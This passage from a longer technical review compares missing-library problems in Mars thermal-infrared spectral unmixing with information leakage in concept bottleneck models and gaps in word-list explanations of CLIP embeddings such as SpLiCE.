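Rampe (2011), in *The Effects of Chemical Weathering on Thermal-Infrared Spectral Data and Models*, mixed basaltic minerals with known amounts of weathering products. In compressed samples, about 20% amorphous silica by weight was enough for the fit to include volcanic glass that wasn't there. This supported Wyatt and McSween's suggestion about the Columbia River lava. Rampe also notes that a very thin silica coating can dominate the thermal infrared spectrum, so a fit with 25% glass doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the rock is glass.

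Small differences between library entries also affected the fit. When the library had a calcium-rich montmorillonite instead of the sodium-rich one in the samples, the fit used zeolites, a different group of minerals, to match a shoulder in the spectrum. Adding the sodium-rich montmorillonite reduced the zeolites to below 10%.

Rampe then tested allophane, which the libraries had lacked. It is a poorly crystalline compound of aluminium, silicon and water that forms when volcanic glass weathers in neutral to mildly acidic water. Rampe synthesised several samples of allophane and related gels and added their spectra to the library. The new fits to Mars included these materials in Northern Acidalia, part of the northern plains, and in two other regions. *Allophane on Mars* describes the northern Type 2 material as consistent with a significant amount of high-silica, allophane-like material.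 *Allophane detection on Mars with Thermal Emission Spectrometer* attributes such material in several dark regions to weathering at low temperature with little water.

These results show that the earlier libraries lacked a plausible candidate, but they don't prove that allophane is present. Modelled amounts were around 10%, close to the detection limit, and a solver can select a new entry because it resembles the true component. Rampe found that true allophanes had spectra distinct from those of other high-silica materials, but the most silica-rich gel had a spectrum similar to that of volcanic glass.

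Another enlarged library gave some evidence against volcanic glass. Rampe reports that Minitti and Hamilton added five glasses with less silica to a library in 2010. The fits included weathering products but none of the five glasses.

### Evidence from other instruments

The Mars Pathfinder lander had provided early support for andesite, though from only one site. Its measurements implied that nearby rock, excluding soil, was 57.8% silica, close to the 58.2% that Hamilton and colleagues had calculated from their Type 2 minerals. Rampe writes that chemical data from orbit, landers, rovers and meteorites are broadly consistent with basalt, and that the TES fits give more silica than those data.

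OMEGA and CRISM, near-infrared instruments on two later orbiters, found clays in some of the planet's oldest terrain but not in the dark northern plains, which is evidence against the clay interpretation. However, thin silica coatings might not show up in the near infrared, so these observations are stronger evidence against clays than against weathering in general.

*Widespread weathered glass on the surface of Mars* (Horgan and Bell, 2012) reports an absorption band centred between 1.10 and 1.16 micrometres in OMEGA spectra from much of the northern lowlands. Iron-bearing glass has a band there, while pyroxene and olivine have theirs at shorter wavelengths. In laboratory mixtures of iron-bearing minerals, the band falls in this range only if at least 80% to 90% of the mixture is glass. Many of the OMEGA spectra also have an unusual slope, like the slope produced by a silica-rich rind that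 forms when acidic water removes other elements from the surface of glass.

The Phoenix lander, at 68 degrees north, provided a limited check from the ground. Its microscope showed black sand grains with dull surfaces over shiny interiors. One broken grain appeared to have a thin rind, though the rind was at the limit of the microscope's resolution.

Horgan and Bell's strongest detections coincide with the highest concentrations of Type 2. They propose that explosive eruptions produced the glass and that later weathering created the rinds, which would be the high-silica component in the TES spectra. If so, the glass found using the first two libraries was real, and Wyatt and McSween were also right that weathering had altered the surface. However, Horgan and Bell could not rule out that the glass itself was rich in silica. In later experiments with acid, Horgan found that leached glass was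 consistent with both the OMEGA and the TES spectra, and that it "may contribute" to Type 2.

### What remains uncertain

Later researchers mostly no longer favor a planet-wide layer of andesite. They generally interpret the northern plains as basaltic material with a poorly crystalline, high-silica component that probably formed at least partly by weathering. That component could be leached glass, silica coatings, allophane-like material, or more than one of these.

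The evidence that changed the interpretation came mainly from outside the original fits. Geography made widespread andesite implausible, laboratory samples showed that weathering products could be mistaken for volcanic glass, and a second part of the spectrum offered little support for clays. Comparing the fit errors of the first three libraries any further could not have provided this evidence.

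Nobody can calculate how wrong each fit was without a sample of known composition from the northern plains. The 25% glass in the first fit could be volcanic glass, a weathering product, or an effect of coatings that don't mix linearly with the rock beneath. The agreement on Type 1 is reassuring but doesn't measure accuracy, because all three libraries could lack the same component.

The Curiosity rover has analysed samples directly, but in Gale crater, far from the northern plains. Its X-ray measurements identified the crystalline minerals and showed that the soil and some rocks also contain amorphous material. *Dissolution Rates of Allophane with Variable Fe Contents* explains that researchers estimated the composition of the soil's amorphous material by subtracting the calculated composition of the crystals from that of the whole sample. The remainder was rich in iron, so it may contain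 hisingerite, an iron-bearing silicate, alongside or instead of allophane.

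## Experiments with concept bottleneck models that lack a needed concept

Researchers build the dictionary into a concept bottleneck model before training, so the network can adapt to it. The infrared light from Mars, by contrast, did not depend on which library geologists used to interpret it.

Such a model has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each named concept, and a head f predicts the label y from those scores alone:

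x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a photograph of a bird, the label is the species, and the scores might be 0.97 for "black wings" and 0.04 for "hooked beak". The training data include the label and the true value of each concept, 0 or 1. A user can read the scores as reasons for the prediction. If a score is wrong, the user can replace it with the true value and have the head predict again. Researchers call this an intervention.

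*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the encoder and the head. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept values instead of the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the head then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the error in the concepts, L_y is the error in the label, and λ is the weight given to the concept error. Soft scores are probabilities, while hard scores are rounded to 0 or 1.

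### How a missing concept gets into another score

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives "scales" as an example of a concept a model needs to recognise reptiles. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of dogs, lizards, snakes and earthworms, and "four legs" is the only labelled concept. The last column shows invented scores that joint training could produce.

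| Animal | True value of "four legs" | Reptile? | Score for "four legs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | No | 0.99 |
| Lizard | 1 | Yes | 0.90 |
| Snake | 0 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Earthworm | 0 | No | 0.01 |

The true value of "four legs" doesn't help identify reptiles, because half of the animals with four legs are reptiles and so are half of those without. At first the head's predictions are no better than random guesses, with an average label error (cross-entropy) of 0.69. But the encoder receives the whole image, including the scales, and its scores for lizards and dogs will differ slightly by chance. The head begins to use that difference. Training then changes the encoder to increase the difference, because this makes the label easier to predict.

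The concept error pushes the scores back towards 0 and 1, but only weakly. The scores in the table have an average concept error of about 0.06. If the head learns to predict "reptile" for any score between 0.05 and 0.95, the label error can fall almost to zero. With λ = 1, the total error then drops from 0.69 to about 0.06, and even with λ = 10 it drops to about 0.58. A narrower gap between the scores would lower the total error further, so stronger concept supervision can shrink the gap without closing it.

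Every score in the table is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. A user would read the lizard's 0.90 as "probably has four legs", but the head uses that score to classify the animal as a reptile.

### Why this differs from unmixing

In unmixing, the spectra are fixed, so their geometry determines which other materials a missing material's light is attributed to. In a concept bottleneck model, joint training can create overlap between "four legs" and "scales" even if the two don't resemble each other. Unlike an unmixing error, the resulting error improves the prediction.

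A concept bottleneck model also has no residual that could show an analyst that a concept is missing. Its head receives only the concept scores, so any information it uses about the missing concept must be in those scores.

Some leakage happens without any feedback from the label, and this kind is closer to unmixing. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using only images of other digits. They then trained a separate head to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two scores. The true concept values were always zero, so the head's accuracy should have been 50%, but it reached 69%.

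A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the score carries information about which digit an image shows. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this as a projection in which the encoder maps the data to a space with fewer dimensions and preserves some of the data's structure.

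Rounding the scores removes most of this information, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. (Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite the paper as finding that hard scores leak more than soft ones, but it traces the leakage it observed to soft scores.)

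### A test with one concept withheld

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a case in which they knew exactly which concept was missing. They generated three independent random numbers, computed seven input features from them, and defined three concepts, one for whether each number was positive. The label was whether at least two of the numbers were positive. They then trained a joint model with labels for only two of the concepts.

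They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the true values of the two named concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because those concepts disagree in half of all cases and the third concept then decides the label. The model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

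The scores mixed concepts even when all three were labelled, and each score predicted the other concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Withholding a concept made this mixing worse. It also made the weights in the head harder to interpret, and one of the concepts appeared more important for the label than it was.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a, b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

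CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept, ĉᵢ is its score in the model, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the reptile example, the true value of "four legs" gives no information about the label and the score fully determines it, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), similarly compares how much two concepts' scores reveal about each other with how much their true values do. The team averages both measures over all concepts. It counts one model as leakier than another if both measures are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same.

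A model can have leakage that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. The team trained two models on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images, using different levels of concept supervision. Both had essentially perfect concept and label accuracy. When the team replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a head trained on those values, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight versions of the datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score.

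CTL and ICL use single scores and pairs of scores, so they could miss information about the label that appears only when the head combines several scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage as the information soft scores add about the label once the hard values are known, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes another measure based on information theory.

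*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, which makes them useless, and retraining. If the model still predicts the class well, it must be using information that the concept labels don't contain. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly because its head could recover the class from continuous concept scores.

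### Withholding concepts from five datasets

Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets. They first trained a head on only the true values of the remaining concepts to find out how much those concepts could explain.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Concepts kept | Accuracy from all true values | Accuracy from those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Whether at least two of three hidden numbers are positive | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
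| dSprites | One of 8 classes of flat shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | One of 12 classes of solid objects | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB | One of 200 bird species | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained soft, joint models at low, intermediate and high levels of concept supervision, giving 15 comparisons between complete and incomplete sets. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of them.

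At low supervision, the models with missing concepts predicted the label about as well as those with a complete set, so leakage made up for nearly all of the missing information. At high supervision, their accuracy fell. A developer who checked only label accuracy would therefore not detect the missing concepts in the models that leaked most.

Even with a complete set of concepts, leakage levelled off above zero as supervision increased, and very strong supervision sometimes made the models fail to learn the task. Logits, which are scores without upper or lower limits, leaked more than probabilities because they can carry more extra information.

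Concept embedding models give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the concepts from CUB left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the label, but not with concept accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that embedding models may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models.

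### Why a poor head looks like a missing concept

A model can also leak when its concept set is complete but its head is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but a linear head, which can only add up weighted scores, gets at most 75% of cases right if all combinations are equally common. In the test with three random numbers, the best possible accuracy without the third concept is also 75%. In both cases, joint training can raise accuracy by putting the information that the head needs into the scores.

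To test this, Parisini and colleagues gave soft models a linear head and changed the labels of three datasets so that they depended on combinations of concepts. On dSprites and 3dshapes, a linear head trained on the true concept values now reached only 80.7% and 85.9% accuracy. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, and strong concept supervision generally did not prevent it.

A high leakage score therefore doesn't identify the cause. The team recommends training several heads on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones. If accuracy recovers, the original head was too simple. If no head does well, the concepts are probably insufficient, and the remedy is to add more. The team concludes that if no further labels are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with that dataset.

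### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this conclusion would rule out concept models for most real tasks. Labelling many concepts for every example is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Models that get their concepts automatically from other AI models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept sets are probably incomplete too. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the information missing from the concepts has to reach the head another way.

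He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the part of the model's representation outside the named concepts keeps all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation means the information about a named concept stays in the part that a correction changes. In the reptile example, the model would store "scales" in a separate number without changing the "four legs" score.

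His main experiment used CUB with 22 of its 112 concepts. An independently trained model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, whose head also received 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the named concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

The 26-point gap overstates the effect of the missing concepts. In the test by Parisini and colleagues, a head given the true values of 22 CUB concepts reached 83.6% accuracy. That head was more flexible than the independent model's linear one, but the difference in accuracy suggests that many of the independent model's mistakes came from wrong concept scores. The unnamed numbers can compensate for those errors as well as for missing concepts.

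Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the heads used the concepts by listing each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). He asks why anyone should call one model interpretable and not the other. But this comparison covers only the largest weights. Unnamed numbers outside the top five could each have a small weight and still strongly affect the prediction together.

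His argument that a partial explanation is still useful is more convincing. If the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain the label either, and it is less accurate. But its scores contain everything the head used, which isn't true of the named scores in a hybrid model.

### What happens when a person corrects a score

In the reptile example, suppose a user sees a score of 0.90 for the lizard's "four legs" and corrects it to 1. The head has learned to associate scores near 1 with dogs, so its answer changes from "reptile" to "not a reptile". The correction is accurate, but it makes the prediction worse because it erases the information about scales.

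Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of this risk. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy might use its tumour grade score to store signs that the cancer has spread. If a doctor corrected the grade, the recommendation would then change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

When Espinosa Zarlenga corrected concepts in the incomplete CUB task, several leaky models barely improved or got worse. With all 112 concepts, the same models improved, though less than the independent model. Their poor response to corrections therefore came from leakage and missing concepts together.

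He found that an additional training objective, L_int, largely fixed this problem. For each training example, it replaces all the concept scores with their true values and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong label. This trains the head to use the corrected values, and the encoder to keep other useful information where a correction won't erase it. With L_int, the hybrid model became more accurate as he corrected more concepts. L_int also increased the overlap between the hybrid model's five largest weights and the independent model's, which was only 2.0 without it.

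L_int works less well when a model has nowhere else to store the missing information. In a test on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, joint models with soft scores and L_int were more accurate than independent models before corrections, but their accuracy dropped as the scores were corrected.

L_int trains the model for the case where all concepts are correct, but a person usually corrects only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting only some concepts can do arbitrarily large harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The head may have learned to produce the right label from a wrong concept score combined with the unnamed numbers. Correcting only the score then creates a combination that the head has not learned to handle.

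They tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders.

| Training | Change in average label error after all corrections | Largest increase along the way, on average | Label accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without L_int | +0.0198 | Not given | 77.9% |
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 78.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | Not given | 0.0004 | 78.1% |

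L_mono is a new objective that penalises the model whenever another correction increases the label error. With L_int alone, the error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of correction orders. Adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4%. Both percentages count any increase above that level, however small, so they make the harm sound worse than it was. Still, the harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained, which is where developers are most likely to allow leakage.

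### How far an unnamed channel bypasses the concepts

The 500 extra numbers in the hybrid model are a side channel, a route from the input to the head that bypasses the named concepts. Like the residual in unmixing, a side channel can hold what the dictionary lacks. But the head uses the side channel to make predictions, and nothing in ordinary training limits it to the missing concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried giving their model a third, unnamed score, hoping it would capture the withheld concept. The score's AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs. Sometimes the score contained information about the two named concepts instead, so an analyst couldn't assume that it represented the missing concept.

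Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much models depend on such channels. They replaced the channel's output with a constant, so that predictions could vary only with the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same after this replacement. They tested several designs on photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are not enough to determine the labels, and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts identify both digits and the task is to add them.

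Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, even in the digit task with flexible heads, which could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. The scores may somewhat overstate this reliance, because for these models the replacement was often an average of the channel's outputs, a value the head may never have received in training.

Penalising models for differences between their predictions with and without the channel made them depend on it less. In one test, a linear head predicted whether a celebrity was young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unnamed numbers. The penalty shifted the largest weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalised models also responded more strongly to corrections.

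But a strong response to corrections doesn't prove that a model ignores its side channel. A head can rely on both a concept and the channel, so correcting the concept changes the prediction even though much of the evidence remains unnamed. Debot and Marra also show that a measure of completeness can be misleading. If the channel contains only information that is also in the concepts, the concepts count as complete, even if the head ignores them and uses only the channel.

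In the digit task, simple heads couldn't compute the sum from the concepts, so they could be accurate only by using the channel. One design that chooses among logical rules also failed at first, but it became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its channel when Debot and Marra gave it rules learned by a decision tree. A better head can't do the same for the celebrity photographs, because the concepts don't contain the information it needs.

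## Tests of explanations drawn from a fixed list of words

A concept bottleneck model can change its scores during training to make up for a missing concept, but a word list that researchers apply after training can't affect the model. The problem is therefore again close to unmixing, with word vectors in place of library spectra. Much of this work builds on SpLiCE, which explains a CLIP image vector as a short weighted list of words and phrases.

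### Building the word list

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary broad enough to cover every concept CLIP might have learned. They took it from the captions of LAION-400M, the training data for most versions of CLIP, after discarding captions for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. They kept only common entries, removed near-duplicates, and dropped any two-word phrase whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its words' vectors.

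Each filter can leave out a concept that CLIP encodes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports that CLIP has specific directions for nudity and violence, which a method can identify and suppress only if its word list includes terms for them. The paper recommends ConceptNet, which has more than 1.3 million concepts, including such terms. ConceptNet's many synonyms help fit the vectors closely, but near-synonyms also raise the dictionary's coherence, which makes it easier to fit a missing concept under the wrong name.

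Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which an image vector is exactly a sparse sum of word vectors. The conditions are that each image contains few concepts, that CLIP ignores incidental details such as lighting and camera angle, that CLIP's vectors add linearly, and that an image gets the same vector as text with the same content. The proof in their appendix uses a fifth condition, that each concept's vector is the vector of a word. A gap in the vocabulary breaks this condition even if the other four hold. They don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, and their results conflict with the condition that CLIP ignores incidental details, since the explanations include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

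### Aligning images with words

Before any correction, pairs of random photographs from MSCOCO, a set of captioned pictures, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as did pairs of random captions. Pairs of one random photograph and one random caption averaged about zero. Non-negative sums of word vectors therefore could not reach the region containing the image vectors, so the team subtracts each group's average from its vectors and then rescales every vector to length one.

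The lasso's penalty makes the weighted sum of word vectors too short, so the team rescales it to length one, adds back the average image vector and rescales again. The reconstructed vector can then replace CLIP's own.

After centring, the average similarity was zero for all three kinds of pair. This is nearly automatic, because subtracting the average from a set of vectors makes their average dot product about zero, so it doesn't show that a photograph is close to the words that describe it. In another measurement from the same appendix, also after centring, a word and the same word preceded by "not" had an average similarity of 0.61, and photographs were less similar than that to their own captions. A similarity of 0.61 corresponds to 37% of a vector's squared length, which suggests that a caption typically leaves most of its photograph's vector unexplained.

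### Good accuracy from a poor reconstruction

Bhalla and colleagues tested the reconstructed vectors with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP chooses the class whose name has the text vector closest to the image's vector. The table compares CLIP's own vectors with vectors reconstructed from 20 to 35 words.

| Test images | CLIP's own vectors | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
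| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words per image, which is far too many to read, accuracy on ImageNet matched CLIP's at 55.2%. On CIFAR100, another set of labelled photographs, it rose from 75.0% to 76.8%. Individual predictions can differ even when accuracy is equal. The rise on CIFAR100 means that at least 1.8% of the predictions changed, and the drop on VOC2007 means that at least 9% did.

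The rebuilt vectors were often a poor match for CLIP's. The team compared its 15,000 words with 15,000 random directions and with 15,000 atoms learned from MSCOCO. The words gave much better classification than either, but often reproduced CLIP's vectors no better than the random directions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which uses SpLiCE as a baseline, found that the fit improves with more concepts and is worse for a larger version of CLIP with the same number of concepts.

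Bhalla and colleagues think the unexplained part is mostly "non-semantic" information that words can't express. Missing words, loose alignment and imperfect linearity could also contribute, and the accuracy test can't separate these causes. The score depends only on how an image vector compares with the vectors of the class names, so losing a concept irrelevant to those classes would not lower it. The residual is large for ordinary images too, so one more missing concept would be hard to notice in it.

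Some evidence suggests that the weights can be accurate for words in the list. For photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the team plotted the average weights on "convertible" and "yellow" by year, and these averages generally followed the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars closely. This checks averages over many photographs, for two concepts that are easy to name.

### What takes the place of a missing word

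If the list lacks a word for a concept, the solver approximates the concept with words that overlap with it, as the general bias formula describes. In an invented example, an image vector consists entirely of the concept "curly-coated retriever", which the list lacks. The concept has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both "poodle" and "retriever dog", which have a similarity of 0.3 with each other. Least squares gives each of the two words a weight of 0.46 and reproduces 55% of the energy. The 45% residual would not look alarming by the standards of these reconstructions.

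SpLiCE represented ImageNet's photographs of curly-coated retrievers as a combination of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues write that these words perfectly describe the breed's main characteristics, and they are a good description. But the list doesn't show whether CLIP combines separate concepts for curly fur, retrievers and the colour black, or has one direction for the breed that happens to resemble all three, because either could produce the same list.

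Other substitutions are less helpful. For photographs of kimonos, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. The team attributes this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. A gap in the vocabulary could also produce this result if "doll" was the closest available word for some feature of the clothes or pose.

Substitutes like these are hard to spot because words with similar vectors usually have related meanings, so the resulting list reads as a fluent description of the picture. In a user study, people judged SpLiCE's explanations of 20 ImageNet photographs more relevant to the images and more informative than those from two other methods. But people can judge only whether the words suit the photograph, not whether the list omits a concept the model used. The study also included only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

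### Changing the vocabulary

The most direct evidence about missing words comes from ImageNet, where many classes are animals whose names don't fit into one or two common words, such as "red-breasted merganser". When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, accuracy increased significantly. The original list had therefore lacked something the task needed, and neighbouring words had not fully made up for it. The team doesn't report which words lost weight when the correct names became available. Part of the gain comes from the test itself, which scores images against those same names.

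The team then used CIFAR100 to compare the 10,000 most common LAION words with the 5,000 most common. The shorter list gave lower accuracy but the same cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original vectors. Halving the vocabulary had removed useful concepts without affecting the usual measure of fit. A list of 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions performed almost exactly like the LAION list on both measures, but both lists come from image captions, so they probably share many gaps.

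Replacing the vocabulary with one written by a language model made accuracy and fit significantly worse. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, ran similar tests with a later method. It rebuilds CLIP vectors from short descriptions, discards the residual and trains a linear classifier on what remains. Their descriptions came from atoms that a sparse autoencoder found in CLIP's image vectors. Average accuracy over three datasets fell when they instead used a language model's list, a standard set of WordNet concepts or concepts extracted from a different image model. Accuracy stopped improving at around 300 concepts.

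These drops measure the information that each vocabulary loses after a new classifier has adapted to it, not how wrong an explanation of the original classifier was. With its own concepts, the method was on average only 0.41 percentage points less accurate across 11 datasets than a classifier using the full CLIP vectors, so a short list can keep nearly all the information a task needs.

However, Gong and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the candidate concepts, with low scores for shortcuts such as descriptions of the background, and removed the low-scoring concepts. If CLIP's vector for a bird includes information about the water behind it, the filtered explanation has no word for water, but its words for the bird's features may still carry part of that information. Volunteers in the user study rated explanations higher with this filter, although it removes the concepts that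 would reveal that the model relied on a shortcut.

### Removing a weight is a different test

Several experiments set a word's weight to zero after the fit. This removes the word's contribution and leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas deleting the word from the dictionary and refitting would let similar words replace it. Bhalla and colleagues used the zeroing method on a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds and had learned to rely on the background. They removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 60%, so these words did carry some of the background information. They had to remove several words because one concept can be spread over many entries, and the remaining errors may come partly from background information under other words.

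*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes the same kind of removal for pairs of videos. Removing one matched concept lowered the similarity between two videos more with SpLiCE than with the paper's own method, GRACE, because SpLiCE tends to put most of the weight on its first few concepts. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE's approach to compare text vectors before and after training on a task, but does not include an intervention test.

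Word lists can also explain models other than CLIP. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues trained a linear map from another vision model's activations to CLIP's space, where they could compare the mapped activations with word vectors. A classifier that used only the similarities to 28 attributes reached 93.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 94.5% reached with the attributes' true labels. But the similarities predicted the attributes themselves with an AUC of only 0.8. The similarities probably contained information about the classes beyond the attributes they were named for, which is the same leakage seen in trained bottlenecks.

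Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, used such maps to test which concepts a classifier needs. They mapped an activation into CLIP's space, erased some concepts, mapped the result back and checked the prediction. With SpLiCE, replacing the original vector with the rebuilt one often changed the prediction of the image classifier VGG19 before they had erased any concepts. This left no usable cases for some groups of images, so they dropped SpLiCE for VGG19.

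The linear maps can't be the whole explanation, because the team's other two erasure methods used the same maps and remained usable. One of them changes only the erased concepts' part of the vector and keeps the residual. The word lists for VGG19 had only 200 entries, so SpLiCE's full vocabulary might have done better. Still, the unedited reconstruction is easy to check before removing a concept. If it already changes the model's answer, a change after the removal doesn't show that the concept mattered.

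The evidence on missing words is therefore limited. These studies measure how a vocabulary affects accuracy or fit, or how removing a weight affects an output. None of them deletes a word that clearly describes an image, solves for the weights again and records which other words gain weight, as Koeppen and Hamilton did with minerals. Such a test would take little effort with a word list.

### A possible sign of poor coverage

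*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduced TEXTER, which is designed to explain a classifier's decision rather than describe the whole image. It finds the units that contributed most to the prediction and generates a picture that strongly activates them. It then maps that picture's activation into CLIP's space and returns the three closest descriptions from a concept bank. For each class, the bank normally holds 100 descriptions from a language model and 30 from a model that takes the image as input.

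Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER can't retrieve a relevant concept that is missing from the bank, so the explanation may be incomplete or biased. They suggest that uniformly low similarities or unstable rankings can indicate poor coverage, and that the user should then expand the bank or adapt it to the subject.

This is sensible advice, but a user would have to know the usual scores for images that the bank covers well. For the classifier ResNet-50, TEXTER's descriptions had an average CLIP score of 0.227 with the artificial pictures, while random descriptions from the same bank had 0.205. The gap is small partly because every caption also contained the class name, but it suggests that scores can be low and similar even when the bank suits the class. The sign would also fail if the missing concept had one close neighbour in the bank, because that neighbour would rank first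 with a high and stable score.

The team also acknowledges that a plausible description can be wrong about the evidence. One classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's explanation included "slender antennae". The team thinks the classifier had mistaken twig-like parts of the background for limbs. If so, the explanation shows what the classifier took the twigs for, but someone who read only the words would not learn that it was responding to twigs in the background.

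### What completeness guarantees

Kůr and colleagues define completeness through three errors, each a root-mean-square average over the same distribution of inputs.

- The reconstruction error is the typical length of the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
- The fidelity error is the typical change in the output when the rest of the network, g, receives the rebuilt activation.
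- The completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the original outputs from the concept weights alone.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activation and then applying g is one of the functions allowed in the definition of completeness. The second is the bound introduced earlier, which assumes g is Lipschitz, meaning it can't amplify a change in the activation by more than a factor of L. For a linear score, L is the length of the weight vector. The errors must also be finite. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone built the dictionary or found the weights, so it applies to word lists too.

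The team measured how close the second bound comes to the actual fidelity error on a ResNet-50, using 25,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three random seeds. They fitted five kinds of learned dictionary, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, on half of the photographs and tested them on the other half. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier layer. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the classifier was not very sensitive to. This may also be why SpLiCE's rebuilt vectors classify well despite their poor fit.

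The concepts' contributions can also add up exactly to the prediction. Kůr and colleagues show that this always happens when the decoder and g are both linear up to a constant. But this prediction is computed from the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the original, so an explanation can fully account for a score other than the model's actual one.

### A small omission that reverses the decision

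The bound guarantees a nearly correct output only if L times the reconstruction error is small compared with the margin of the decision. Suppose an activation is 10u + v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only u. The model computes a score equal to three times the amount of v minus 0.2 times the amount of u, and answers "yes" if the score is positive.

| | Original activation | Rebuilt activation |
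|---|---|---|
| Amount of u | 10 | 10 |
| Amount of v | 1 | 0 |
| Energy | 101 | 100 |
| Score | 3 − 2 = +1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Answer | Yes | No |

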